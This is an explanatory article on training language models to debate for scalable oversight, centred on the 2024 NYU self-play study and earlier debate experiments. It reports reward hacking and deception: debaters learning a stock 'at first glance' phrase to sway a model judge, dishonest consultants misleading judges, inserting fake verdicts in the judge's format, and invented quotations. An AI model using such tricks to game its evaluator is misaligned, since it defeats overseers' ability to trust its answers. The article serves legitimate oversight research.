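# Training language models to debate: the 2024 NYU study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael

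## Debate experiments before the study, 2018 to mid-2024

Arnesen, Rein and Michael, at New York University, trained a language model to win debates against copies of itself, with a second language model as the judge. They reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that the judge answered reading-comprehension questions about 4 percentage points more accurately after this training. Training a model to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

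The study belongs to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater who cannot follow a graduate-level physics solution, or lacks the time to check a literature review, may reward an answer that merely sounds right, and the model then learns to produce such answers. Debate is one proposed remedy. Two models argue for opposing answers, or over one proposed answer, and a judge, either a human or another model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct.

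### The 2018 proposal

The idea of training models to debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The paper proposes debate mainly as a training method. A model debates a copy of itself and the judge's verdict serves as the reward, much as game-playing programs learned Go through self-play. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

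Debate depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues gave an example from arithmetic. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, a count the judge could never carry out. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob points to a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until the range holds a single number, which the judge can test. Alice has to defend a false count at every step, while Bob only has to point to it. The judge sees only one path through the whole argument, but two strong opponents chose that path.

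In complexity theory, debate greatly extends what can be established to a judge H who can do only a polynomial amount of checking. A single agent who offers evidence x for an answer to question q can establish whatever has the form ∃x H(q, x), which is the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and a polynomial number of alternating statements reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy. It assumes optimal play and a judge who makes no mistakes. They worried that people might cling to false beliefs whatever the arguments, or might not understand the debate at all.

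Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A small classifier served as judge and saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, compared with 74.4% without the commitment. The players found their moves by search, so nobody had trained a debater yet. The experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning, and most later work did the same.

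### People as debaters

Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument in prose, so the first natural-language tests used human debaters. Their questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *QuALITY* (2021). Its HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the text, but whose answers readers with unlimited time could agree on. With unlimited time, people answer 89.1% of the HARD questions correctly. For debates, experimenters usually kept only two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

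The early results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to each argue for one answer option and pick supporting excerpts. Judges had 90 seconds with the whole story, the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The arguments may not have helped because they never responded to each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges with little incentive to abstain chose correctly 74.8% of the time from the story and excerpts alone, and 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments added. The difference was not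 statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a hidden-text setup, in which the debaters could read the story but the judge saw only the quotations they chose. The interface marked verified quotations, so a debater could pick a misleading passage but could not pass off an invented one as genuine. Most of the participants came from NYU's student debate team. The judge could question the debaters after each round, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop, with a small points deduction for each extra round.

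Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive and possibly dishonest adviser faces a judge who has no other source of information. This baseline is called single consultancy to distinguish it from the ensembled and double versions that the NYU team added in 2024.

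Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem that a more skilled consultant would presumably make worse. When judges got a debate wrong, 46% of the time the honest debater had left out evidence that would have helped, a mistake that more skilled debaters should avoid.

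Michael and colleagues offered several reasons why debate helped here and not in 2022. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. The judge could ask questions. The judge had also never seen the story and so depended entirely on the debaters, whereas a judge who has skimmed it may pay them little attention. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it cannot show which one mattered. Hiding the text also makes the comparison easier for debate in one respect, because debate is no longer compared with what judges could find out for themselves.

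Judges of fictional stories also start without an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested human judges who already had one. They held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and assessed factual claims about it, and both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

Michael and colleagues ran the same protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judge accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for single consultancy, with no detectable difference between them. They interpreted the human and GPT-4 results as a trend in which judge accuracy rises under debate and falls under consultancy as the debaters become more skilled. But the trend rests on only two levels of skill, and neither six-point shift was statistically significant. GPT-4 was also worse than humans at deceiving judges as a consultant. Judges caught it 87% of the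 time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% for dishonest humans.

### Measuring skill, and a first attempt at training

With models as debaters, an experimenter can produce many levels of skill and see how the judge fares at each. A debater's win rate is how often it persuades the judge, whether or not its answer is correct. Since some answers are easier to defend, opponents debate each question twice and swap sides. Win rates across many pairings then yield Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

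$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time. Computing these figures doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Judge accuracy, by contrast, is how often the judge favours the correct answer. Experimenters measure it on self-play debates so that neither side has the better advocate. Debate is useful for training if judge accuracy rises as debaters get better at winning.

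An easy way to make a debater more persuasive is best-of-N sampling, in which the debater generates N arguments and keeps the one that a scorer, typically a model standing in for the judge, rates highest. Unlike training, this improves the output without changing the model.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, tried both on debaters built from Claude 2, then a recent model from the AI company Anthropic. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's, and the judge read the two together. The reward for an argument was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the score for the rival answer, which made the debate zero-sum. Reinforcement learning used 1,586 two-option QuALITY questions, with 500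 more held back for testing.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, and adding best-of-N sampling raised their Elo ratings further. Judge accuracy on the held-back questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% and then 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions and answer options stayed at about 67%. But these figures track the training of the judge, which was learning from the correct answers at the same time, and each figure pools debaters of every strength. Radhakrishnan's plot of judge accuracy against debater Elo showed no strong effect.

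This explains why accounts of the experiment differ. In his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman cited the rise from 73% to 78% as a sign that the overall system was getting better at finding the truth, which is a fair description of the debaters and judge together. Arnesen and colleagues counted the same work as failing to show that training debaters makes evaluators significantly more accurate. Their reading seems better for the narrower question of what debater training does on its own.

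Radhakrishnan also reported that in early runs, before the judge was trained alongside the debaters, the debaters picked up a stock phrase that swayed the judge. They conceded that the right answer might look correct "at first glance", then argued for the wrong one. This is a small case of judge hacking, which means getting a higher score from the judge by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Training the judge in parallel eliminated the tactic, but this requires correct answers, and debate is meant for questions where none are available.

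### More persuasive debaters without training

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the clearest positive result of the period in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They kept the hidden-text setup on QuALITY-HARD and ran three-round debates. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and could read only the earlier rounds. A tool marked which quotations matched the story. Model judges favour longer arguments, so debaters had at most 150 words per turn and consultants 300, which gave both protocols the same total. Judges also tended to prefer an answer because of its position, so each model judge read every debate twice, with the answer order reversed the second time.

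Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters they compared. They built 20 of them from four language models, using best-of-N sampling and a second method in which another model criticises a draft argument and the debater revises it. For their main comparison they took GPT-4-Turbo and kept the best of 16 arguments:

| Judge | Question and answers only | Single consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
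| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge with access to the full story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate closed much of the gap but not all. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

More importantly, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with overall skill, so when a stronger model debated itself, the correct side had a larger lead. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggested that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left optimisation more room to improve the deceptive arguments. In a debate, an opponent can expose the flaws in these arguments, but a judge who hears only the consultant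 often can't find them.

Part of the upward trend reflects differences between models, because the choice of underlying model was the best predictor of Elo. But accuracy also rose with win rate when Khan and colleagues looked only at best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and strong debaters helped judges whose preferences had not been used to select the arguments. The reliance on verified quotations is a more serious limitation. Judge accuracy fell without them, because a debater on the wrong side could invent a story to support its answer. The model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

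Soon after Khan and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2024, one objection was that its abstract overstated the result. The abstract said that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, but the evidence came from one dataset on which debaters and judge differed only in what they could read. The objection was that the team had found a case where debate works, which is a weaker result than choosing an interesting task and finding that debate works on it. Dan Valentine, a co-author, agreed to add caveats. He said the team had also tried tasks without hidden information, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, and debate had not helped. He thought this was weak evidence, because they had spent only a few weeks on it and had not trained any models. A better test would pair stronger debaters with a GPT-4 judge on questions where the stronger model had a clear lead, and a failure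 there would count against debate. The abstract of the July 2024 revision names the QuALITY task and describes the judges as lacking information "but … otherwise as capable".

### Beyond hidden stories

That same month, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) published a wider test from Google DeepMind, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which covered nine tasks. In three of them, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

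Debate beat single consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues cautioned that this baseline is easy to beat, since the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half of the time. On the hidden-article tasks, debate also beat a harder baseline, the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked even better. On the text tasks without a hidden article, a GPT-3.5 judge did slightly better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than when it answered alone.

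Kenton and colleagues also tested models that argued for the answer they believed, a setup closer to the 2018 proposal than assigning sides. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but it also rejected some right ones. This matters for training because a judge who approves whatever the model already believes will reinforce its mistakes.

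In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters led to higher judge accuracy on the hidden-article tasks, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found, and there was little effect on the other text tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments raised debaters' Elo ratings but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. The team called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N selection was meant to stand in for training.

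It remained uncertain how well best-of-N sampling stands in for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N can only select among arguments that a model already produces, and for GPT-4-Turbo the gains in Elo levelled off beyond 16 samples. Reinforcement learning can change a model's arguments much more, either by improving the evidence or by teaching tricks like the stock phrase that Anthropic's debaters found. Kenton and colleagues named training on the judge's verdicts as the most immediate next step. By mid-2024 nobody had shown that judge accuracy still rises with debater skill when the skill comes from training and the judge stays fixed.

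## How the NYU team trained its judge and debaters

The NYU team published a preliminary report on its debate training about two months before the study. LessWrong's index of posts about debate, *Debate (AI safety technique)*, dates the report to 6 July 2024. In these first debates, each debater wrote one speech for its assigned answer without seeing the other's, and the judge then read both. The team built 16 debaters from two openly available models, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. The debaters differed in their fine-tuning data and in the N of their best-of-N sampling. The team also trained one version of Mixtral with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method it later used in the study.

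### Two harder baselines

Earlier experiments had compared debate with single consultancy, which differs from debate in several ways. The judge hears only one side, and the consultant faces no opponent. If debate does better, it is hard to know which difference is responsible. The team therefore added two protocols that lie between single consultancy and debate.

In ensembled consultancy, the consultant argues for answer A in one transcript and for answer B in another. The judge scores each transcript separately, and the experimenters average the results. If the judge gives A probability a after reading the case for A, and gives B probability b after reading the case for B, the averaged probability of A is (a + 1 − b)/2. This is above one half exactly when a is larger than b, so a general tendency to agree with the consultant cancels out. For example, suppose a judge always assigns a probability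 of 0.8 to the consultant's answer when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Under single consultancy, this hypothetical judge favors whichever answer the consultant defends and is right half the time. Under ensembled consultancy, it is always right. The difference in accuracy between the two protocols measures how much the judge loses by seeing the case for only one answer and by giving the consultant's answer too much or too little credence.

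Double consultancy puts the speeches for both answers into one transcript, so any gain over ensembled consultancy comes from letting the judge compare them directly. Any further gain from debate must come from the debaters being able to reply to each other or from their having trained against an opponent. In a single-turn debate nobody can reply, so the judge reads the same format as in double consultancy and only the training differs. Debaters train to win when the judge reads both speeches, while consultants train to persuade a judge who reads only one.

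In the preliminary results, judge accuracy rose with debater skill, though noisily, and debate beat ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01). But debate and double consultancy did not differ detectably (p = 0.38), and accuracy rose with skill almost identically under both. Without the double-consultancy baseline, the gain would have seemed to come from debate itself, when the judge could get it from any two opposing speeches side by side. The team concluded that debate training might show a benefit only in longer debates, where the debaters can respond to each other, or with more capable models, and went on to multi-turn debates.

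### The two-turn protocol

Arnesen and colleagues kept the hidden-text setup on QuALITY-HARD questions. Each debater defends one of two answers. Both write an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read the two openings and write a second speech, again without seeing the other's. The judge reads all four speeches, with the debaters in random order, then names the debater it thinks is right and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. As in earlier work, the transcript shows which quotations appear in the story.

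A consultant also gives two speeches, the second of which should add new arguments. The judge cannot ask questions. Its instructions for consultancy include warnings that its instructions for debate do not: the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge should trust only verified quotations, and weak arguments are themselves a reason to doubt the consultant's answer. These warnings make single consultancy a somewhat stronger baseline.

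### Fine-tuning the judge

The team found that openly available models made too many mistakes as judges, so it used GPT-4-Turbo, which was much stronger than any of its debaters. Debate is meant for the opposite situation, in which the debaters are more capable than the judge. In this study, the debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story.

One of GPT-4-Turbo's two weaknesses as a judge was poor calibration. A judge is well calibrated if the answers it rates at 70% are correct about 70% of the time. When the team asked GPT-4-Turbo for probabilities, it was overconfident. Overconfidence matters more for training than for picking a winner, because the debaters learn from the judge's confidence. A judge that is nearly certain after every debate gives little information about which of two winning speeches was better.

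The other weakness was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Even before the consultant was trained to persuade, GPT-4-Turbo sided with it 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. At least 22% of the judge's verdicts therefore had to be wrong, which limited its accuracy to 78%. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the study's authors, noted that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments had believed its consultants about 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 60%. Debate can easily outperform a baseline that weak, so the NYU team wanted a judge that started with even odds on whether the consultant was right.

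Arnesen and colleagues made their judge by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They used the same judge for both protocols and trained it to reproduce the human judge's verdict and confidence for each transcript. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong. Anthropic researchers had trained their judge on correct answers instead. The NYU team also tried this in preliminary work but found that human verdicts produced better calibration, probably because they came with confidences. Training on human verdicts also doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

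To cover more questions without letting GPT-4 transcripts dominate the training data, the team used only the first round of Khan and colleagues' consultancies. The human judges gave their verdicts after the third round, so the team paired those verdicts with the first-round transcripts. This mismatch could have taught the judge to be more confident than one round of argument warrants. The team considered the risk acceptable because earlier work had found little difference in accuracy between one round and three, and because the finished judge was close to perfectly calibrated.

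The judge learned to write out a percentage, but the team got better calibration from the probabilities it assigned to the debaters' names. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. When the judge is about to write the winner's name, the probabilities of the two names can serve as its confidence in each debater. These were bunched near 0 and 1 before fine-tuning, but afterwards they spread out and matched how often each side was right. The team was surprised and suggested that the uncertainty in the written percentages had carried over to the names. A simpler explanation is that human judges disagreed on hard cases. If 70% of them choose the first debater in cases that look alike, the best prediction is a 70% probability for that debater's name.

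In the preliminary report, fine-tuning an earlier version of this judge raised its accuracy on self-play debates from 69% to 74%. Its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the original judge did. The team also tried two crude tricks on behalf of the debater with the wrong answer. One repeated the question and that answer at the start and end of the speech, and the other ended the speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own format. Each raised the original judge's error rate by 10 percentage points, but neither affected the fine-tuned judge. This is encouraging, but people came up with these tricks, and training might find others.

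### Teaching a small model to debate

The debaters in the final study started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Because the stories can exceed 10,000 tokens, the team used a version that the company GradientAI had extended to take in 262,000 tokens instead of about 8,000.

Small models are not good debaters at first. In the preliminary work, Llama 2 and Mixtral rambled, made generic points and often used up their allotted length before reaching the main argument. They seemed to be imitating school debaters, even greeting the judge. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, fixed much of this. Arnesen and colleagues used 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from human debaters and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling, which was the strongest debater in Khan and colleagues' experiments. They added 1,716 examples of ordinary instruction-following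 so that the model would keep that ability. They trained the consultant on a similar mixture with 2,530 consultancy speeches.

The result is the SFT model. It can hold a debate, but it has learned only by imitating other debaters, without feedback from the judge. Later training starts from this model and is meant to keep the new model close to it.

### Scoring speeches with branching rollouts

DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one better than the other. In debate, each pair is two speeches for the same answer at the same point in the same debate. Ranking the two speeches is difficult because the judge gives a verdict only at the end, after other speeches have followed.

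The team's solution was a procedure called branching rollouts. The model debates a copy of itself, and one side is called the target. In the first turn, the target writes two alternative openings and the opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the debate, which share the opponent's opening. In the second turn of each version, the target again writes two alternative speeches and the opponent writes one. This produces four complete transcripts, and the judge scores each one.

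A speech's score is the judge's confidence in the target's answer after reading the transcript that contains the speech. A second speech appears in only one transcript, but an opening appears in two, so its score is the average of two confidences. Each round yields three pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches. The team ran two rounds on each of 1,252 questions, producing 10,016 judged transcripts and 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs.

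Second speeches are easier to compare fairly than openings, because the rest of the two transcripts is identical, including the opponent's reply. Different speeches follow each opening, and chance can still affect the score a lot when it averages only two verdicts.

The more confident a speech makes the judge in the debater's assigned answer, the higher its reward, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The experimenters used the answer key to choose the two options and later to measure judge accuracy, but they never gave the debaters any feedback based on it. Any rise in judge accuracy during training is therefore a side effect of the debaters learning to win.

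### From scores to training

In ordinary RLHF, developers first train a reward model on people's preferences and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's outputs score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do this in one step. They began from the usual objective, which is to maximise the reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives output y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model. The model that best meets the objective satisfies

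$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible output and is too expensive to compute. But DPO only needs differences between rewards. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences holds that a rater prefers one output to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This has the same form as the Elo formula, with rewards in place of ratings. Z(x) is the same for both outputs and cancels out. Training can therefore adjust the language model directly. Let π_θ be the model in training, and let s(y) be the reward it implies for output y, without the Z(x) term:

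$$s(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the DPO loss is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr)$$

Each step makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly.

Standard DPO records only which output won. For the NYU team this would have wasted information, because its judge gives a number for each speech. A pair of speeches scoring 0.70 and 0.69 would count the same as a pair scoring 0.95 and 0.05. Arnesen and colleagues therefore replaced the win with a degree of preference. If two speeches have expected judge confidences C₀ and C₁, the target preference for the first is

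$$P = \sigma(\gamma C_0 - \gamma C_1)$$

where γ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts. They used γ = 7 for debate and γ = 10 for consultancy. The model's own preference, P_θ, is the σ expression from the standard loss, applied to the same two speeches. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two,

$$H(P, P_\theta) = -P \log P_\theta - (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)$$

which is smallest when P_θ equals P. As γ grows without limit, P goes to 1 for any speech with a higher score, and the formula turns back into standard DPO. Nvidia published a very similar method at about the same time.

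The full loss has one more term, which the study prints as + α π_θ(y_w), with α = 0.005. Taken literally, this is a mistake, since minimising the loss would then make the better speech less likely, while the accompanying text describes a small supervised loss that encourages the model to raise that probability. The team presumably meant the usual form of such a loss, −α log π_θ(y_w|x), which falls as the speech becomes more likely. Without this term, training could reduce the loss by making both speeches less likely, as long as the worse one's probability fell further, because the main part of the loss depends only on the gap between them.

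Suppose the target's first opening leads to two transcripts in which the judge's confidence in the target is 0.70 and 0.60, and its second opening leads to two with 0.50 and 0.40. The openings' scores are the averages, 0.65 and 0.45. With γ = 7, the target preference for the first opening is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

| Pair | Scores | Target preference | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
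| Openings | 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Second speeches after the first opening | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Second speeches after the second opening | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 |

The team set β to 0.5. Ignoring the small supervised term, the loss on the pair of openings is lowest when the odds of writing the first opening rather than the second are e^(1.4/0.5), or about 16, times what they were in the SFT model. Standard DPO has no such minimum, because its loss keeps falling as those odds rise.

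The reward does not have to be the confidence itself. The team also tried its logarithm, under which doubling the confidence always counts the same, and its logit, log(C/(1 − C)), which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. It trained a debater for one iteration with each version and had the debaters compete. These are the win rates of the two alternatives:

| Reward | Against the SFT model | Against standard DPO | Against plain confidence |
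|---|---|---|---|
| Log of confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Logit of confidence | 76% | 71% | 42% |

The team chose plain confidence as the reward because it had the highest win rate. The table suggests that using the judge's confidence at all matters more than choosing the best formula for it. Win rates do not depend on the correct answers, so the team did not select the reward based on how accurate it made the judge.

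### Two iterations

In the first iteration, the SFT model debated itself to produce 7,512 pairs and then trained on them. The resulting model debated itself to produce another 7,512. For the second iteration, the team went back to the SFT model and trained it on both sets, a total of 15,024 pairs. The study's main results come from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during this second run. The team trained the consultant the same way, with the judge's confidence under single consultancy as its reward. They did not train separate consultants for ensembled and double consultancy, which are only different ways of judging the same consultant's speeches.

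To save memory, the team used low-rank adapters, which add a much smaller set of weights and train only those. It also chose DPO over PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, because DPO is easier to implement and tune. With PPO, a model keeps producing new outputs and receiving rewards for them, so it can find a weakness in the judge and learn to exploit it. DPO learns from a fixed set of outputs, and the NYU debaters received new verdicts only once, between the two iterations. They had much less opportunity for judge hacking than in a long run of reinforcement learning, which limits what the experiment can show about how debate holds up under training.

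## What the 2024 study found and how it compares with Khan et al.

Arnesen and colleagues tested their debaters and consultants on questions from the QuALITY-HARD validation set. Some of the human debates in their training data used questions from the same set, so they dropped every question that appeared in those debates or shared a story with one that did, which left 433.

### The gain from training

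The debaters learned to win more often. The team held a round-robin tournament between checkpoints and used the resulting Elo ratings to calculate how often each checkpoint would beat an average one. This win rate was 31% for the SFT model and 67% for the fully trained model. In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the SFT model 82.5% of the time, close to the 82% expected from their Elo ratings.

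Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, or about 17 of the 433 questions, when the fully trained model debated itself than when the SFT model did. Arnesen and colleagues reported p < 10⁻⁶ for the difference but didn't name the test in their paper.

The reported p-value is too small to come from a comparison of two checkpoints with one verdict per question. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.9 points and a p-value of about 0.17. Comparing the verdicts question by question is more sensitive, but even if 17 had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a sign test would give p ≈ 0.000015. The reported test must therefore use more data. It is most likely a test for a trend across all the checkpoints, since the paper's appendix gives p-values for the relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy. A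 trend test can show that accuracy rose during this training run, but not how much the gain would vary if the team trained the debater again. Accuracy also rose with skill among debaters that the team trained separately for one-turn debates, which is some reassurance.

The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with the SFT consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time (the paper gives both 50% and 52%). But the judge was no more accurate with the trained consultant than with the SFT one. Arnesen and colleagues suspected that the judge was sceptical of the SFT consultant because the judge had learned from human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants, and the SFT model was either less skilled or unfamiliar.

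Simple arithmetic shows what this means. Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability c when it is correct and w when it is wrong. Since each case occurs half the time,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{c+w}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{c+(1-w)}{2}$$

If accuracy stayed at 68%, the average for single consultancy, then a win rate of 36% means that c is 54% and w is 18%, and a win rate of 50% means that c is 68% and w is 32%. On these assumptions, training made the consultant 14 points more convincing both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the improvement didn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

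### Where debate's lead comes from

The 4-point gain compares the same debater before and after training. A separate set of results compares the protocols, with judge accuracy averaged over all checkpoints:

| Protocol | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
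| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

The team classed a question as easier if the SFT debater chose the correct answer when asked which answer to defend. It did so on 66% of the questions. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easier and harder questions (p < 10⁻⁴ in each group), so the benefit of training extended to the harder ones.

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points. Scoring a case for each answer and averaging the results accounts for 4 of them, and letting the judge read the two cases together accounts for another 3. That leaves 2 points for the features that distinguish debate from double consultancy, which are the debaters' replies to each other and their training against an opponent. Those 2 points come almost entirely from the harder questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. This pattern would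 be encouraging if it held up, since debate is meant for hard questions, but there are only about 150 harder questions, and Arnesen and colleagues did not report a test of the difference between harder and easier ones.

Judges were equally accurate after one-turn debates, in which debaters cannot reply to each other, and two-turn debates, so the replies seem to have contributed very little. Either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other or the judges did not benefit when they did. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

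The published transcripts give some support to the first. In one, two copies of the fully trained model debate whether a man rehearsing a proposal to his girlfriend wants a temporary arrangement or a permanent marriage. In its second speech, one debater objects that its opponent's quotation is not in the story, then gives the same sentence as the correct wording. The transcript marks both as genuine quotations. The same debater had already accused its opponent of false quotation in its opening speech, before it had read anything its opponent said. One transcript can't show how common this is, but a judge would be right to ignore refutations of this kind.

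This is a problem for the original argument for debate, which relies on one debater exposing the other's false claims. It is also consistent with Khan et al.'s finding that, in debates of up to six rounds, extra rounds did not help model judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady.

Training against an opponent seemed to improve the judge's accuracy. One-turn debate and double consultancy differ only in how the speakers trained, so comparing them isolates the effect of that training. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint.

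The team's preliminary one-turn debates had shown no such advantage, perhaps because most of those debaters had not been through DPO.

### What the models learned

Training changed how the models quoted the story. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the SFT model's. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotes than its SFT version, although this trend varied so much that it was barely significant. The consultant also became repetitive, and by the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first, even though it was instructed to include new material.

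Arnesen and colleagues suggested that competition discourages low-effort tactics. A bare assertion may convince a judge who reads nothing else, but it looks weak beside an opposing speech with evidence. If repeating a claim works equally well for true and false answers, rewarding repetition can raise a consultant's win rate without making the judge more accurate. This explanation fits the consultancy results, though the team did not test which tactics caused them.

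Khan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern without training any debaters. Their stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while the weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. Human judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater arguing for the correct answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. In both studies, better debaters seem to help mainly by showing the judge more of the relevant text.

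However, quoting more of the story doesn't always give the judge better evidence. In the debate about the proposal, the debater arguing for permanent marriage twice quotes a long passage in which the man kicks a broken lift door. Counting quoted words measures how much of the story reaches the judge, but not whether the quotes are relevant to the question.

To check whether the models had learned to persuade judges in general or only the judge they trained against, the team also had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judge the same checkpoints. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The team interpreted this as a sign that debaters learn arguments that are useful to any judge, whereas consultants learn the quirks of one judge.

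This is encouraging, but the two correlations don't measure quite the same thing. A debater's win rate depends on which of two speakers the judge prefers, so a general tendency to agree with speakers cancels out. A consultant's win rate depends directly on that tendency, which fine-tuning had reduced in one judge but not the other. Some of the difference between 0.98 and 0.51 could therefore come from the judges rather than from what the consultants learned. Both judges are also OpenAI models of the same generation, so they may share weaknesses.

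### How the results compare with Khan et al.

| | Khan and colleagues | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
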